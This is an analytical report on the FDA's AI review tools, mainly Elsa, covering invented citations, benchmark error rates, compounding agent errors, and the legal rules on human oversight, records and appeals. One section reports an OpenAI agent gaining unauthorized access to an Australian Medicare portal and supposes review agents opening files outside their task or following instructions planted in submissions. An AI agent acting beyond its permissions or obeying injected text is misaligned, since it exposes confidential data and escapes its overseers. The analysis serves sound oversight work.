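The best-known failure of the FDA's AI tools is inventing studies, which is one of the easiest errors to catch because a reviewer who looks for the study will not find it. An omitted result or a slightly altered number is harder to notice. If an agent makes such an error, it can also cause errors in the agent's later steps before anyone reads the output.

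### Invented sources and misreported research

A language model generates text that resembles its training data, and references follow a regular pattern of surnames, year, title and journal. A model can therefore produce a convincing reference to a study that nobody carried out. Suppose a reviewer asks a model whether a class of drugs has damaged children's kidneys, and it answers yes, citing a 2019 study of 1,200 patients. If she repeats the claim in a memo with only that citation and the study doesn't exist, the memo has no evidence for the claim, even if it is true.

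Three current or former FDA employees told CNN that Elsa, the agency's AI tool, made up studies, and staff also said that it misrepresented real research, according to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*. CNN spoke to six current and former employees for Sarah Owermohle's report, *FDA's artificial intelligence is supposed to revolutionize drug approvals. It's making up studies*, which Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) dates to 23 July 2025. Three had found Elsa helpful for work such as meeting notes and summaries. "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," one employee said. NOTUS also reported citations to nonexistent studies and broken links, according to EHN's *New AI tool at FDA faces trust issues and tech growing pains*.

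A month before the CNN report, Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, told a conference that Elsa "can't hallucinate" because it forces citations when staff work on documents. Regulatory Focus' *FDA: If used for document libraries, Elsa cannot hallucinate* (2025) reports that he later narrowed the claim, saying that Elsa could not hallucinate if it searched a document library and had to cite it, but that without a library it could, like any other model. The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents or misrepresents drug research* quotes his similar reply to CNN, that Elsa was "no different from lots of" other language models. An HHS spokesperson told Futurism that CNN had relied on "disgruntled former employees" and on people who had never used the current version.

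The staff accounts are credible, since Walsh conceded the basic point and NOTUS reported the same problem. But they do not include an error rate, and even a low rate could affect many replies. Walsh said in June 2025 that about 6,000 employees used Elsa each week. If each made ten requests a week and 1% of the replies contained an invented source, staff would receive 600 such replies weekly.

It is unknown whether Elsa 4.0, which the FDA announced in May 2026, invents fewer sources than earlier versions. In announcing it, the FDA said that experts verify "all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation", but gave no error rate. The Decoder repeated the 2025 accounts that spring without new test results, and no independent measurement of Elsa 4.0 appears to be public.

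The closest substitute is *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test that researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington developed with FDA staff who assess generic drugs. *FDARxBench* tested ten language models on 17,223 questions about 700 drug labels. The labels did not answer 3,935 of the questions, so the correct response to those was to decline. Nine of the models each invented answers to between 0.3% and 3.9% of them. The tenth, Claude Opus 4.6, did so for 22.6%, even though it was the most accurate of the ten on simple factual questions when it had the whole label.

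Opus 4.6 was also the model least likely to refuse a question that the label did answer. On average, the ten models wrongly refused 17% of questions that needed one section of the label and 28% of those that needed two. A regulator could get fewer invented answers by choosing a more cautious model, but its reviewers would then get more refusals on questions that the file does answer. The low rates of invented answers may also underestimate the problem, because the researchers made most of the unanswerable questions easy to recognize by inserting a medical term that appears nowhere in the label.

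The same test helps assess Walsh's claim about forced citations, because the models had to cite the passages that supported each answer. Even the best model's citations reached an F1 score of only 0.53 against the reference passages for one-section questions, and 0.46 for two-section questions. Some of these mismatches are harmless, because labels often state the same fact in several places. Forcing citations can prevent a model from inventing a study, but the model can still misrepresent a real one or cite a real passage that doesn't support its answer.

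### Omissions and altered details

An answer can also be wrong because it leaves something out. The search may not return the right passage, or the model may overlook it in a long input. When Xiong and colleagues gave models only the passages containing the answer, average accuracy was 79% on questions about one section of the label and 74% on questions about two. When they gave the models the whole label, accuracy fell to 53% and 40%. The models also had to supply citations when given the whole label, which may explain part of the fall, but accuracy was lower on longer labels too.

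These percentages probably understate the models' accuracy. Another language model graded the answers against short reference answers, and it could mark a fuller answer wrong. In a sample of 19 factual answers, it rejected a third of those that people judged correct. If it rejected a third of all correct answers, the true accuracy with the whole label would be about 80% instead of 53%. The same correction would raise the 79% to more than 100%, so the grader's error rate can't have been that high in both settings. The size of the error is uncertain, but the drop from 79% to 53% is too large to ignore.

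Xiong and colleagues also tested the search step alone. For one-section questions, vector search returned 75% of the needed passages in its top ten results, keyword search returned 80%, and a combination of the two returned 81%. Chew and Yang's description of Elsa suggests that it uses vector search. Elsa's search may well be better than the one tested, which used a small model from 2020. Still, drug labels use standard phrases, which favors a search for exact words, and the FDA could test whether combining the two methods helps on its own files.

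A more recent study tested agents, rather than single replies, on clinical trial protocols. A protocol is the plan for a trial, and FDA reviewers read it to learn who could take part, what the trial measured and when. *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (Lin, Low and colleagues, 2026) covers 150 public protocols with a median length of 122 pages. The researchers, from the University of Illinois and the clinical-trial software company Medidata, had agents extract particular information into a fixed format. Five experts prepared the reference answers. The nine models tested included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

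The best agent reached an F1 score of 87.8% on the criteria for joining a trial, but 67.4% on endpoints, the outcomes a trial measures. Agents generally opened the right pages and made their mistakes when copying or organizing the information. Endpoints were difficult partly because protocols scatter them across the synopsis, main text and tables, and agents missed some. Missing the relevant pages accounted for 37.5% of the faulty runs on the tables that schedule each test and visit.

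The main problem in the entry criteria was inexact copying. Lin and colleagues found 308 changed numbers and 167 changed comparison signs in text that was otherwise almost word for word. In one case, "≥ 100 meters" became "> 100 meters". A patient who can walk exactly 100 meters qualifies under the first version but not the second. A reviewer who relied on the second version could wrongly accuse a company of enrolling an ineligible patient.

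Nine agents each had to process 134 protocols for this task, so there were about 0.4 such changes per protocol. A typical protocol had about 30 criteria, so nearly all of them kept their numbers and signs. This makes the errors hard to find, because a reviewer who checks five criteria and finds them all correct has learned little about the other 25.

Results like these go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 54.7% on the schedule tables, and Opus 5, released in July, scored 86.0%. But the best agents have stayed between 83.7% and 86.8% since July, so the remaining errors may take longer to remove.

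### Different answers to the same question

A reviewer who repeats a query may get a different answer. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature determines how often it picks a less likely word. Since every word affects the ones after it, a small early difference can lead to a different conclusion. An agent's answers can vary more because a slightly different search query may return different documents.

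In its report on the May 2026 conference, Skadden warns that this variation calls the reproducibility of AI-assisted analyses into question. For example, two safety reviewers might separately ask an AI tool how many of the 20 liver-failure reports on the migraine drug have another plausible cause, and one might get six and the other nine. Unless they compare answers, neither has reason to doubt the result. If a tool answers such a question correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, exactly one of the two reviewers will get the right answer in 32% of cases.

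A model's settings can matter as much as the choice of model. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) cites an experiment by Heckmann and colleagues in which models judged whether a drug caused a reported harm. Adjusting the temperature setting raised the models' agreement with human experts from 45% to 72%. Someone using a finished tool would probably never see that setting, and the FDA's public descriptions of Elsa do not give it.

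Lopez and colleagues set their system's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next word. This makes answers much more repeatable, but if the tool misreads a footnote, it may do so the same way every time. Running it three times and taking the majority answer has a similar weakness. If errors were independent, this would raise accuracy from 80% to about 90%. But if all three runs misread the same footnote, the reviewer gets three matching wrong answers and more confidence than she should have.

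### Counting papers instead of weighing them

Skadden reports that Musser, the FDA's food research official, warned at the May conference that AI does not interpret the quality or nuance of scientific evidence. His example of 100 papers against three was about toxicology, but the problem could arise wherever reviewers use published studies.

One cause is the material the tool retrieves. A search ranks papers by how well they match the query, regardless of how well the studies were designed. The abstract states the conclusion, while the reasons to doubt it, such as an unrealistic dose or many missing patients, are often deep in the paper. Suppose five studies of 20 patients each report that a drug raises blood pressure, and one study of 2,000 patients finds no effect. Counting papers gives five to one in favor of the effect. If the studies are otherwise equally good, the large one should get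 about 95% of the weight. If the large study lost half its patients, the reviewer has to reconsider that weight, and counting papers or patients can't determine what it should be.

Musser's statement is probably too absolute as a description of what models can do, because a reviewer can instruct a model to grade each study's design, size and dropout rate against a checklist. But he was describing tools his own staff use, and being able to apply a checklist does not show that a model's grades match a toxicologist's. FDARxBench and the protocol study do not test this, because each answer is in a single document.

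Lopez and colleagues built software that divides the assessment of an adverse-event report among four agents, which search the literature, check the drug label, look for objective evidence and reason about the clinical case. A person then reads the agents' reasoning and scores each case on the Naranjo scale, ten questions whose total score classifies a drug as a definite, probable, possible or doubtful cause. The literature agent retrieves at most three articles from PubMed, a public database of medical research, and reads only their titles and available abstracts, so it can easily miss the best study and flaws in the studies it finds.

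The researchers took 215 reports from the FDA's adverse-event database, which contained 1,562 combinations of a drug and an event, and compared the results with expert assessments. The final classification agreed in 79.4% of combinations. On the question of whether something other than the drug could have caused the event, agreement was 85.4%. That sounds good, but most cases received the same score on this question, which makes agreement by luck likely. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

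κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was only 0.27 for the question on other causes, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 80% of cases. This question requires the judgment that made the migraine example difficult, since that patient had also taken an antibiotic.

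The figures also partly reflect the judgment of the junior assessor who assigned the scores. The same assessor had apparently drafted the expert assessments used for comparison, which may have made the two sets of scores more alike.

Giving the model similar cases that experts had already scored might help. In 60 combinations, this raised agreement on other causes from 65.0% to 83.3%. But Lopez and colleagues chose combinations where the first attempt had differed from the experts on at least one question, so there was more room for improvement than usual. They also could not confirm that the saved scores were the system's original ones.

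### Errors carried from one step to the next

A small error rate per step can become a large one over a whole task. If an agent takes n steps, each one is right with probability p, and the errors are independent, then:

P(all steps right) = pⁿ

With 20 steps and p = 0.98, this gives 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. One task in three would contain at least one error. The result depends heavily on both numbers:

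| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

To get 95% of 20-step tasks completely right, an agent would need an accuracy of about 99.7% per step.

The damage an error does depends on whether later steps use the faulty result, and the formula does not account for this. Suppose an agent summarizes 20 letters between the FDA and a company, one per step. An error in the third summary affects only that summary, and on average 0.4 of the 20 summaries are wrong. Suppose instead that each step builds on the one before, so that the first error makes every later step wrong. The chance that the whole task is right is still 67%, but the average number of wrong steps rises to 3.7.

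Lin and colleagues saw errors spread this way within a single table. When an agent misread one merged cell in a schedule, all the marks after it on the page could shift. A reviewer using the extracted table might then believe that patients had a heart tracing on day 8, when the protocol required it on day 1. If the drug affects the heart mainly in the first hours, she might wrongly conclude that the company had looked for the effect too late.

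Errors are often not independent. An agent that enters the wrong application number at the start may get every later step wrong. If 2% of tasks fail in this way and the rest are perfect, each step is 98% accurate and 98% of tasks are completely right. At the other extreme, if no two errors fell in the same task, 20 steps with an error rate of 2% each would leave only 60% of tasks completely right. The figure of 67%, which assumes independent errors, lies between these two. Clustering leaves more tasks completely right, but the errors can be harder to detect because the results all come from the same wrong file and agree with one another.

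Later steps can also repair earlier errors, most easily those that produce an error message. In the protocol study, agents averaged about two failed tool calls per run on the schedule tables, but execution failures accounted for at most 3.6% of faulty runs on any task. The agents usually received the error message and tried again. When an agent misreads a table cell, it gets no such message, so it continues with the wrong value.

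To catch these silent errors, Lin and colleagues added a verification loop to an agent that uses a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B. After the agent writes a draft, a fresh session compares it with the protocol and reports specific errors with page numbers. The agent corrects them, and the process runs at most twice. This raised the F1 score for entry criteria from 72.2% to 82.3%. The score for endpoints rose only from 62.0% to 65.5%, and the score for the disease under study did not improve.

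This pattern makes sense, since a second reading can reveal that a number differs from the source. It helps less when the model misunderstands what the source means, because the fresh session uses the same model and may misunderstand it too. For regulators, automatic checks therefore suit copied figures better than interpretations. A check can also introduce errors. If a final check repaired half of the faulty 20-step tasks, the share of correct tasks would rise from 67% to 83%, but if it also spoiled 5% of the correct ones, the share would rise only to 80%.

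A reviewer cannot judge an agent's reliability by the length of its log, because some turns add risk and others are attempts to fix mistakes. On the schedule tables, GPT-6 Astra averaged 16 turns and scored 86.8%, while Claude Sonnet 5 took 69 turns and scored 74.7%. But in the same study, Opus 4.6 took about 20 turns and scored 54.7%.

### How far the tests apply to an agency's own tools

These studies used public documents and did not test Elsa. The three sets of results also measure different things:

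| Test | Material | What it measures | Main obstacle to applying it to Elsa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | 700 drug labels | Answers, citations and refusals by single models | Labels are far shorter than applications |
| Lin and colleagues | 150 trial protocols | Extraction by agents | Reviewers also interpret what they extract |
| Lopez and colleagues | 215 adverse-event reports | Causality scores that a person assigned from agents' reasoning | Results include the person's judgment |

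The models also differ. Elsa probably runs mainly on Google's Gemini, which neither of the first two studies tested. Lopez and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for two of their four agents and a DeepSeek model for the others. Even with the same model, Elsa's instructions, search software and access to data could change the results considerably. In the protocol study, adding task instructions and, for most tasks, the verification loop raised the smaller model's scores by 6 to 59 points.

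Elsa may do better than these tests suggest, because the FDA can adapt its prompts to its own forms and companies submit much of their data in standard formats. It may also do worse, because an application may be hundreds of times as long as a protocol and old files contain scans. Depending on the task, up to 31.5% of the protocols had relevant content missing or garbled in the digital text, so the agents had to read it from page images. The tests' percentages therefore should not be used to estimate Elsa's error rate. The types of error are more likely to carry over, especially copying mistakes and omissions from long files, because models from several companies made them.

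The FDA could reduce this uncertainty with little effort by testing Elsa on FDARxBench, a public benchmark that its own staff helped to create, and publishing the scores next to those of other models. REN Bench, the agency's internal testing framework, might already produce comparable figures. Osborne Clarke's *EU pharma regulators publish annual AI observatory report* (2026) notes that European regulators say tools for validating and auditing AI have not kept up with its adoption. The regulators have made the accuracy and reliability of AI tools a research priority.

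### Actions outside the assigned task

The failures described so far produce a wrong document. An agent can also take actions that nobody requested, if its permissions allow them. For example, an agent preparing a review memo might find a page missing and open another company's file to fill the gap, or send the sponsor a question before the reviewer has approved it.

The most relevant public case involved a government health website, not a regulator's tool. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorized access to files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. It said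 its models were trying to look up answers and took "actions we did not intend".

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI did not notify the government until 10 September, about three months later. He said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems failed to detect the breach. Emails and text messages later revealed delays and worries within the government as well, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

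No comparable event at a medicines regulator appears in published accounts of Elsa, HALO or the European tools. This is only mildly reassuring, because the Australian government did not know about its own case for three months, and a regulator might likewise not notice if an internal agent opened a file it had no reason to read.

The FDA says Elsa has no direct connection to the internet, which makes it harder for an agent to reach an outside website. The greater risk is inside HALO. Read-only access would stop an agent from changing records there, but the Australian case shows that an agent can do harm just by reading. If an agent opened a competitor's manufacturing file during a review, the agency could not undo the disclosure by deleting the memo.

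Text inside a submitted document can also steer an agent, so it may follow instructions that did not come from agency staff. A written instruction to stay within the task is weak protection, because the agent may make a forbidden request anyway. Limiting its access to what the task requires is stronger, especially if the software alerts someone whenever it refuses a request. An agent that repeatedly requests files it is not allowed to have is worth investigating, even if every request fails.

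## What human oversight the FDA requires

The FDA has said in press statements that its staff check what its AI tools produce before using it officially, but no statute or regulation requires this check. The binding rules are decades older than the tools and apply to the decision rather than the software. An authorized official must make the decision, the agency must document the reasons in its file, and the sponsor can contest the decision. A White House memorandum also requires testing and oversight for "high-impact" AI, but agencies judge for themselves which of their uses qualify.

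| Source of the rule | Who must check what, and when | What happens if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Statutes and FDA regulations | The responsible officials document the basis for each significant decision when they make it | A supervisor or a court can send the decision back |
| White House memorandum | The agency tests high-impact AI before use and monitors it afterwards | The agency must stop using it |
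| FDA internal policy | Little is public | Managers can discipline staff, but outsiders can rarely enforce the policy |
| FDA public statements | Staff verify AI outputs before official use | The FDA has named no consequence |

### The FDA's public statements

When the FDA released its agentic tools in December 2025, it described them as optional for staff. In an email to the news outlet Stat, a spokesperson called the tool "exploratory" and said that the agents do not make regulatory decisions, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Deploys Agentic AI to Assist Regulatory Reviews*. He added that staff review and validate all AI outputs before they enter "any official regulatory action". The FDA also told Stat that the agents would not replace human judgment, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA doubles down on its push into AI*.

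In May 2026 the FDA made a broader promise, saying that experts verify all inputs and analytic processes as well as how staff use the outputs. This is practical for short answers, since an employee who gets ten a week and spends five minutes checking each one needs less than an hour. It is much harder for an agent's work, because a reviewer has to search the file herself to verify that the agent missed nothing. The FDA probably means that staff choose the question, look at the sources and decide what to use, which is a weaker check than the one it described.

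In November 2026 the FDA described the role of SI, its new label for AI, as "assistive". It also said that SI outputs in its foods program would inform its staff's scientific analysis but not replace it, according to National Law Review. These statements describe the roles of SI and staff but don't set a standard for how thoroughly anyone must check the outputs, how qualified the checker must be or what record the checker should leave.

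The phrase "official regulatory action" clearly covers an approval or a warning letter, but it may not cover the choice of which adverse-event reports to read first or which factories get a one-day visit. AI can influence these choices without producing a document that someone later validates, and the FDA has not said whether its promise applies to them.

Use of Elsa is voluntary, so one reviewer may rely on it for a task that a colleague does by hand, and a sponsor cannot tell from the type of application whether AI was used. To have a decision overturned, a sponsor would have to show that the decision itself was unlawful or wrong, not merely that staff broke a promise in a press release.

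### Two councils and little published policy

The FDA could turn its statements into instructions for staff. In July 2025 it was setting up two agency-wide AI councils, one for internal use and one for policy on AI in the products it regulates, according to Akin's *FDA Announces AI Councils Amid Calls for Greater Agency Transparency* (2025). Existing councils in parts of the agency were to continue. HBW Insight's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the drug center's council, which took over work from three separate bodies.

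Officials at the February 2026 FDA meeting called the two agency-wide bodies the AI Internal Council and the AI Policy Council, according to Citizen Portal. The November update mentioned an internal operations council and an external policy council. These are probably the same bodies, though the agency may have reorganized them after its AI leaders left. In July, Fakhouri told BioPharma Dive that it was unclear how agency-wide AI work was led and governed.

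The internal council matters more for checking outputs. Akin presumed it would write the policies and procedures for Elsa. Those procedures and the council's charter, members and minutes do not appear to be public, so outsiders do not know whether the council must approve a custom agent before staff share it or can withdraw one that makes mistakes. The FDA has published a charter for its Inspectional Affairs Council, so it could publish one for this council too.

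A reviewer might ask Elsa for the history of a drug's dose and copy two paragraphs of the answer into an assessment. A usable policy would specify whether the reviewer should open every cited letter or only some, whether to mark the paragraphs as AI-drafted, and where to save the log. Skadden reports that FDA officials have described validating prompts as part of quality assurance. The policy also has to cover the answers, because a well-tested prompt can still produce a wrong answer about a particular file.

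### The White House memorandum on high-impact AI

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), usually cited as M-25-21, set the rules for AI across the US government. Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued the memorandum on 3 April 2025. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum and was still the governing policy in August 2026.

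AI is high-impact under M-25-21 if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including human health and safety. Since the definition refers to "a" principal basis, an AI output could qualify even if an official also relied on other evidence.

The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as food safety mechanisms and the medically relevant functions of medical devices. The review of drug and device applications is not on the list. But the list is not exhaustive, so an FDA tool can still qualify under the general definition. If it does, the agency must follow seven minimum practices. The right-hand column below applies them to a hypothetical tool that selects factories for one-day inspections:

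| Practice | What M-25-21 requires | Possible application |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test before use in a way that reflects real-world outcomes | Score factories whose full-inspection results are already known |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, data, effects and costs | Estimate how many bad factories the short visits will miss |
| Monitoring | Look for errors and changes after deployment | Fully inspect a random sample of "low-risk" factories |
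| Training | Train the operators regularly on the specific system | Teach staff what the score leaves out |
| Human oversight | Ensure intervention and accountability, with a fail-safe where practicable | Name an official who can override the ranking |
| Remedies | Offer affected individuals timely human review and appeal, when appropriate | Use the existing channels for companies' complaints |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate | Collect investigators' reports of misjudged sites |

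An agency reviewer who did not help develop the tool must check the impact assessment for gaps, and the official who accepts the risk must see the reviewer's comments and sign. This signature is separate from the one on any later regulatory decision.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed these practices, and must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply. The requirement has two main exceptions. A department's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them, but the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. The FDA's one-day inspection pilot might qualify, but the agency has not said whether anyone certified it.

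When the AI risk management deadline passed, HHS had neither posted an updated inventory nor answered reporters' questions, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Some other departments avoided the requirements by relabeling their tools. For example, the Department of Energy reclassified two Copilot tools as not high-impact. HHS reported more AI uses for 2025 than any other agency. Agencies varied substantially in how they disclosed high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. None of this coverage identifies an FDA review tool that HHS classed as high-impact.

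HHS could argue that Elsa falls outside the definition because people check its work. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, used similar reasoning in August 2026 for AI in federal hiring. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM concluded that an AI output generally is not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the work. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that under this reading a tool can strongly influence an outcome without being subject to the safeguards.

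OPM's opinion sets demanding conditions, and it does not bind the FDA's scientific reviews. If a director signs after reading an AI summary and nobody has independently reviewed the study data, the summary could, by OPM's reasoning, be a principal basis for the decision. Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. Anex-Ries's objection is strongest where an agency merely asserts that its staff check the outputs, because the agency then avoids the testing that could show whether those checks are good enough.

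OMB can demand an agency's documentation, but the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a sponsor cannot sue the FDA for skipping an impact assessment.

A later memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), covers the purchase of language models. It required agencies to give users a way to report outputs that violate its principles, which include truthfulness, by 11 March 2026. A reviewer who receives an invented study might be able to report it this way, but the requirement doesn't oblige anyone to check outputs.

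### How a decision becomes official

Congress gave the health secretary the power to approve or refuse products. The secretary has delegated it to the FDA, which delegates it to officials in particular positions. An AI agent holds no such position, so it cannot lawfully approve a drug. This legal limit is a firmer basis than any press statement for the claim that agents do not make decisions.

The main rule on documentation is 21 CFR 10.70, a federal regulation from the 1970s that applies to every significant FDA decision. The employees who handle a matter must ensure that its administrative file is complete. The file must include the documents that explain the basis for the decision, such as reviews, memos, letters and meeting minutes. It must also include the responsible employees' recommendations, including significant disagreements and how the agency resolved them.

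The author of each document must date and sign it, and nobody may alter or remove it once it is final. An AI-drafted memo therefore needs a human author, who takes responsibility for all of it. If Elsa's draft reports nine fainting cases when the records contain five, the author who signs it is responsible for the error. But the regulation does not require the author to record that Elsa wrote the draft or how they checked it. A colleague who worked on the same application and doubts the count can add his own signed memo to the file, so staff can formally object to an AI output that their superiors have accepted.

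The public can read part of this file. The FDA must publish its "action package" within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient. The package includes the staff's reviews, a summary of the main disagreements, and the names of employees who took part and agreed to be named. Under the same law, a scientific review is considered the reviewer's work, and neither the reviewer nor her managers may change it once it is final. The law has no rule on how much of the text software may write.

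For the riskiest devices, the FDA publishes a summary of the safety and effectiveness data behind an approval. A company applying to market a device can also request a substantive summary of the reasons for a significant decision. These documents could help outsiders find a false citation or a misquoted result, though usually only after the FDA has decided.

### Prompts, logs and drafts

A signed review may not contain enough information to trace an agent's mistake. In the earlier example of the pancreatitis memo, only the log would show that the agent had used last year's label.

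Agencies must decide separately what to keep under the Federal Records Act, which requires them to preserve evidence of their decisions and activities. On 21 August 2026 the National Archives issued *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which covers prompts, outputs, audit trails and other AI materials. Using AI does not by itself create a federal record, but the materials may qualify as one. The Archives added that no single approach would suit every case, according to *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026).

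FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* reports that AI use for "personal convenience" falls outside the retention rules. A reviewer's use of Elsa to shorten her own email would probably qualify. An agent's list of the adverse-event reports it excluded as duplicates is different, because it helps explain how the agency reached its count. Many cases are harder to classify, such as a summary that a reviewer read but did not quote.

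The guidance covers only the Federal Records Act and sets no policy on AI governance or on disclosing electronic evidence in lawsuits. Even if the FDA preserves a log as a federal record, it does not have to put the log in the administrative file for a particular drug. If the agency expects a lawsuit, it may have to preserve material that the records rules would let it delete.

Section 10.70 requires the FDA to document the basis for a decision, and an agent's search may be part of that basis, so there is a case for putting the agent's logs in the file. But the FDA never had to file every database query or handwritten note, and thousands of pages of tool results could bury the documents that matter. Filing full drafts might also discourage staff from testing ideas. A sensible rule would be to file the log whenever a conclusion depends on a search that no person repeated. For the pancreatitis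 memo, the file would include the query, the label version and the list of excluded reports, but not the agent's rejected wordings.

Even then, a court might not see the logs. In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency's internal deliberative documents are normally not part of the record that judges review. The FDA would probably argue that prompts and drafts are deliberative. A list of the reports an agent retrieved is closer to factual material, so a company would have a better argument for obtaining it.

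### Whether the FDA must tell sponsors

No rule specifically requires the FDA to tell a sponsor that staff used AI on its application. The complete response letter the agency sends when it cannot approve a drug must describe the specific deficiencies it found, but does not have to identify any software staff used to find them.

In June 2025, ten days after Elsa's launch, Shapiro and Cato noted that if sponsors knew about the AI, a review team's use of it could become an issue in appeals, where a company might argue that the tool had unduly influenced the decision. The FDA asks companies a similar question about the influence of software that supports doctors' decisions. Skadden advises companies to check the agency's letters for signs of AI-generated reasoning and to challenge any conclusions that lack good scientific evidence. But a letter's style is a poor guide to whether software wrote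 it, because people also write vague or repetitive letters.

The FDA has argued for more openness about the reasons for its decisions. Its *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (October 2026) cites a 2015 internal analysis of companies' announcements that the FDA had not approved their products. The companies left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness. If investors and patients benefit from seeing the FDA's reasons, a sponsor could also benefit from learning how the agency reached a disputed finding, because the sponsor knows its own data best and can quickly spot a misread table.

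Precise references would help a sponsor much more than a general notice that "AI assisted this review." If the FDA writes that nine patients fainted and cites the page and the dataset query, the sponsor can check the claim whether a person or an agent made it. A general notice could apply to almost every application and would not help the sponsor find an error. It might also lead to appeals about the tool when the real disagreement is scientific. Disclosing the AI's role becomes important when the sponsor cannot trace a finding to a page or query, for example when an agent reports that it searched the literature and found no supporting study.

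### Appeals and court review

Under 21 CFR 10.75, a sponsor can ask an FDA employee's supervisor to review the employee's decision, and can then take the matter further up the agency. For significant decisions on devices, the sponsor has 30 days to request a review. The supervisor must rely on the administrative file, and if the sponsor presents new information, the matter returns to the lower level for reconsideration.

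This appeal procedure can correct many AI errors even if no one knows that AI caused them. The company can point to the dates in its dataset if a review wrongly includes four patients who fainted after treatment ended, or cite a favorable study in the application that Elsa's summary left out. But the appeal is an independent check only if the supervisor goes back to the evidence, because a supervisor who uses Elsa on the same file might get the same error.

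A company can challenge the FDA's final decision in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, judges ask whether the decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious"; they do not repeat the scientific review. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and satisfactorily explain how the facts support its choice. Courts judge the reasons the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers cannot defend the decision with new ones later.

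An AI error is therefore most likely to matter in court if it appears in the FDA's stated reasons for a decision. If the FDA refused a drug mainly because of a study that turned out not to exist, a court would probably set the refusal aside and send the case back to the agency. But if the agency had also given a sound and sufficient reason, such as a failed clinical trial, the court could treat the false citation as harmless and uphold the refusal.

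A company would find it much harder to win by arguing that the director relied on an AI summary without reading the evidence. Courts presume that officials did their work properly, and in *United States v. Morgan* (1941) the Supreme Court disapproved of questioning a cabinet secretary about how he had studied the record. Courts usually allow such questioning only when there is strong evidence of bad faith. Because the company could rarely question the director about how she checked the documents, it would need to find a visible mistake in them.

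Many decisions never reach this stage. In *Nostrum Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2022), the appeals court in Washington held that the company could not challenge a complete response letter there because the letter was not a final order. The applicant has to correct the problems, or request a hearing and obtain a final refusal, which can take a long time.

Courts are even less likely to review mistaken approvals. The sponsor has no reason to complain, and other people often cannot show the direct injury required to sue. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), for example, the Supreme Court held that a group of doctors could not challenge the FDA's relaxed rules for the abortion drug mifepristone. Competitors can sometimes sue, but they may care more about their own market than about an overlooked safety result. If an agent misses a safety problem and the FDA approves the drug, patients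 are the most affected but may never learn of the error.

No published court decision or internal appeal appears to have depended on an output from Elsa. This is only weak evidence that the tool works well, because sponsors often don't know whether FDA staff used it and may prefer to correct an error quietly during the review.

### One standard for sponsors, another for the agency?

The FDA expects more documentation when a company uses AI to produce evidence. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on the credibility of AI models that support decisions about drugs and biological products. Citizen Portal reports that officials still described it as a draft in February 2026. Guidance of this kind recommends an approach and does not legally bind companies. The draft has seven steps:

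1. Define the question the model should help answer.
2. Define the model's context of use, meaning its exact role and the other evidence available.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

The risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a model predicts which trial participants have a low risk of a life-threatening reaction and can go home after taking the drug. The model strongly influences the decision because it determines who stays under observation, and an error could kill someone. The company would therefore need strong evidence that the model works.

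If a sponsor used a language model to count fainting cases in doctors' notes and presented the total as evidence of safety, the FDA would want to know how the company tested the model and how many cases the model missed. The FDA has published no comparable test of Elsa, which one of its reviewers might use to search the same notes for cases the sponsor overlooked. If Elsa wrongly found none and the reviewer closed the question, the missed case could harm patients as much as one missed by the sponsor's model.

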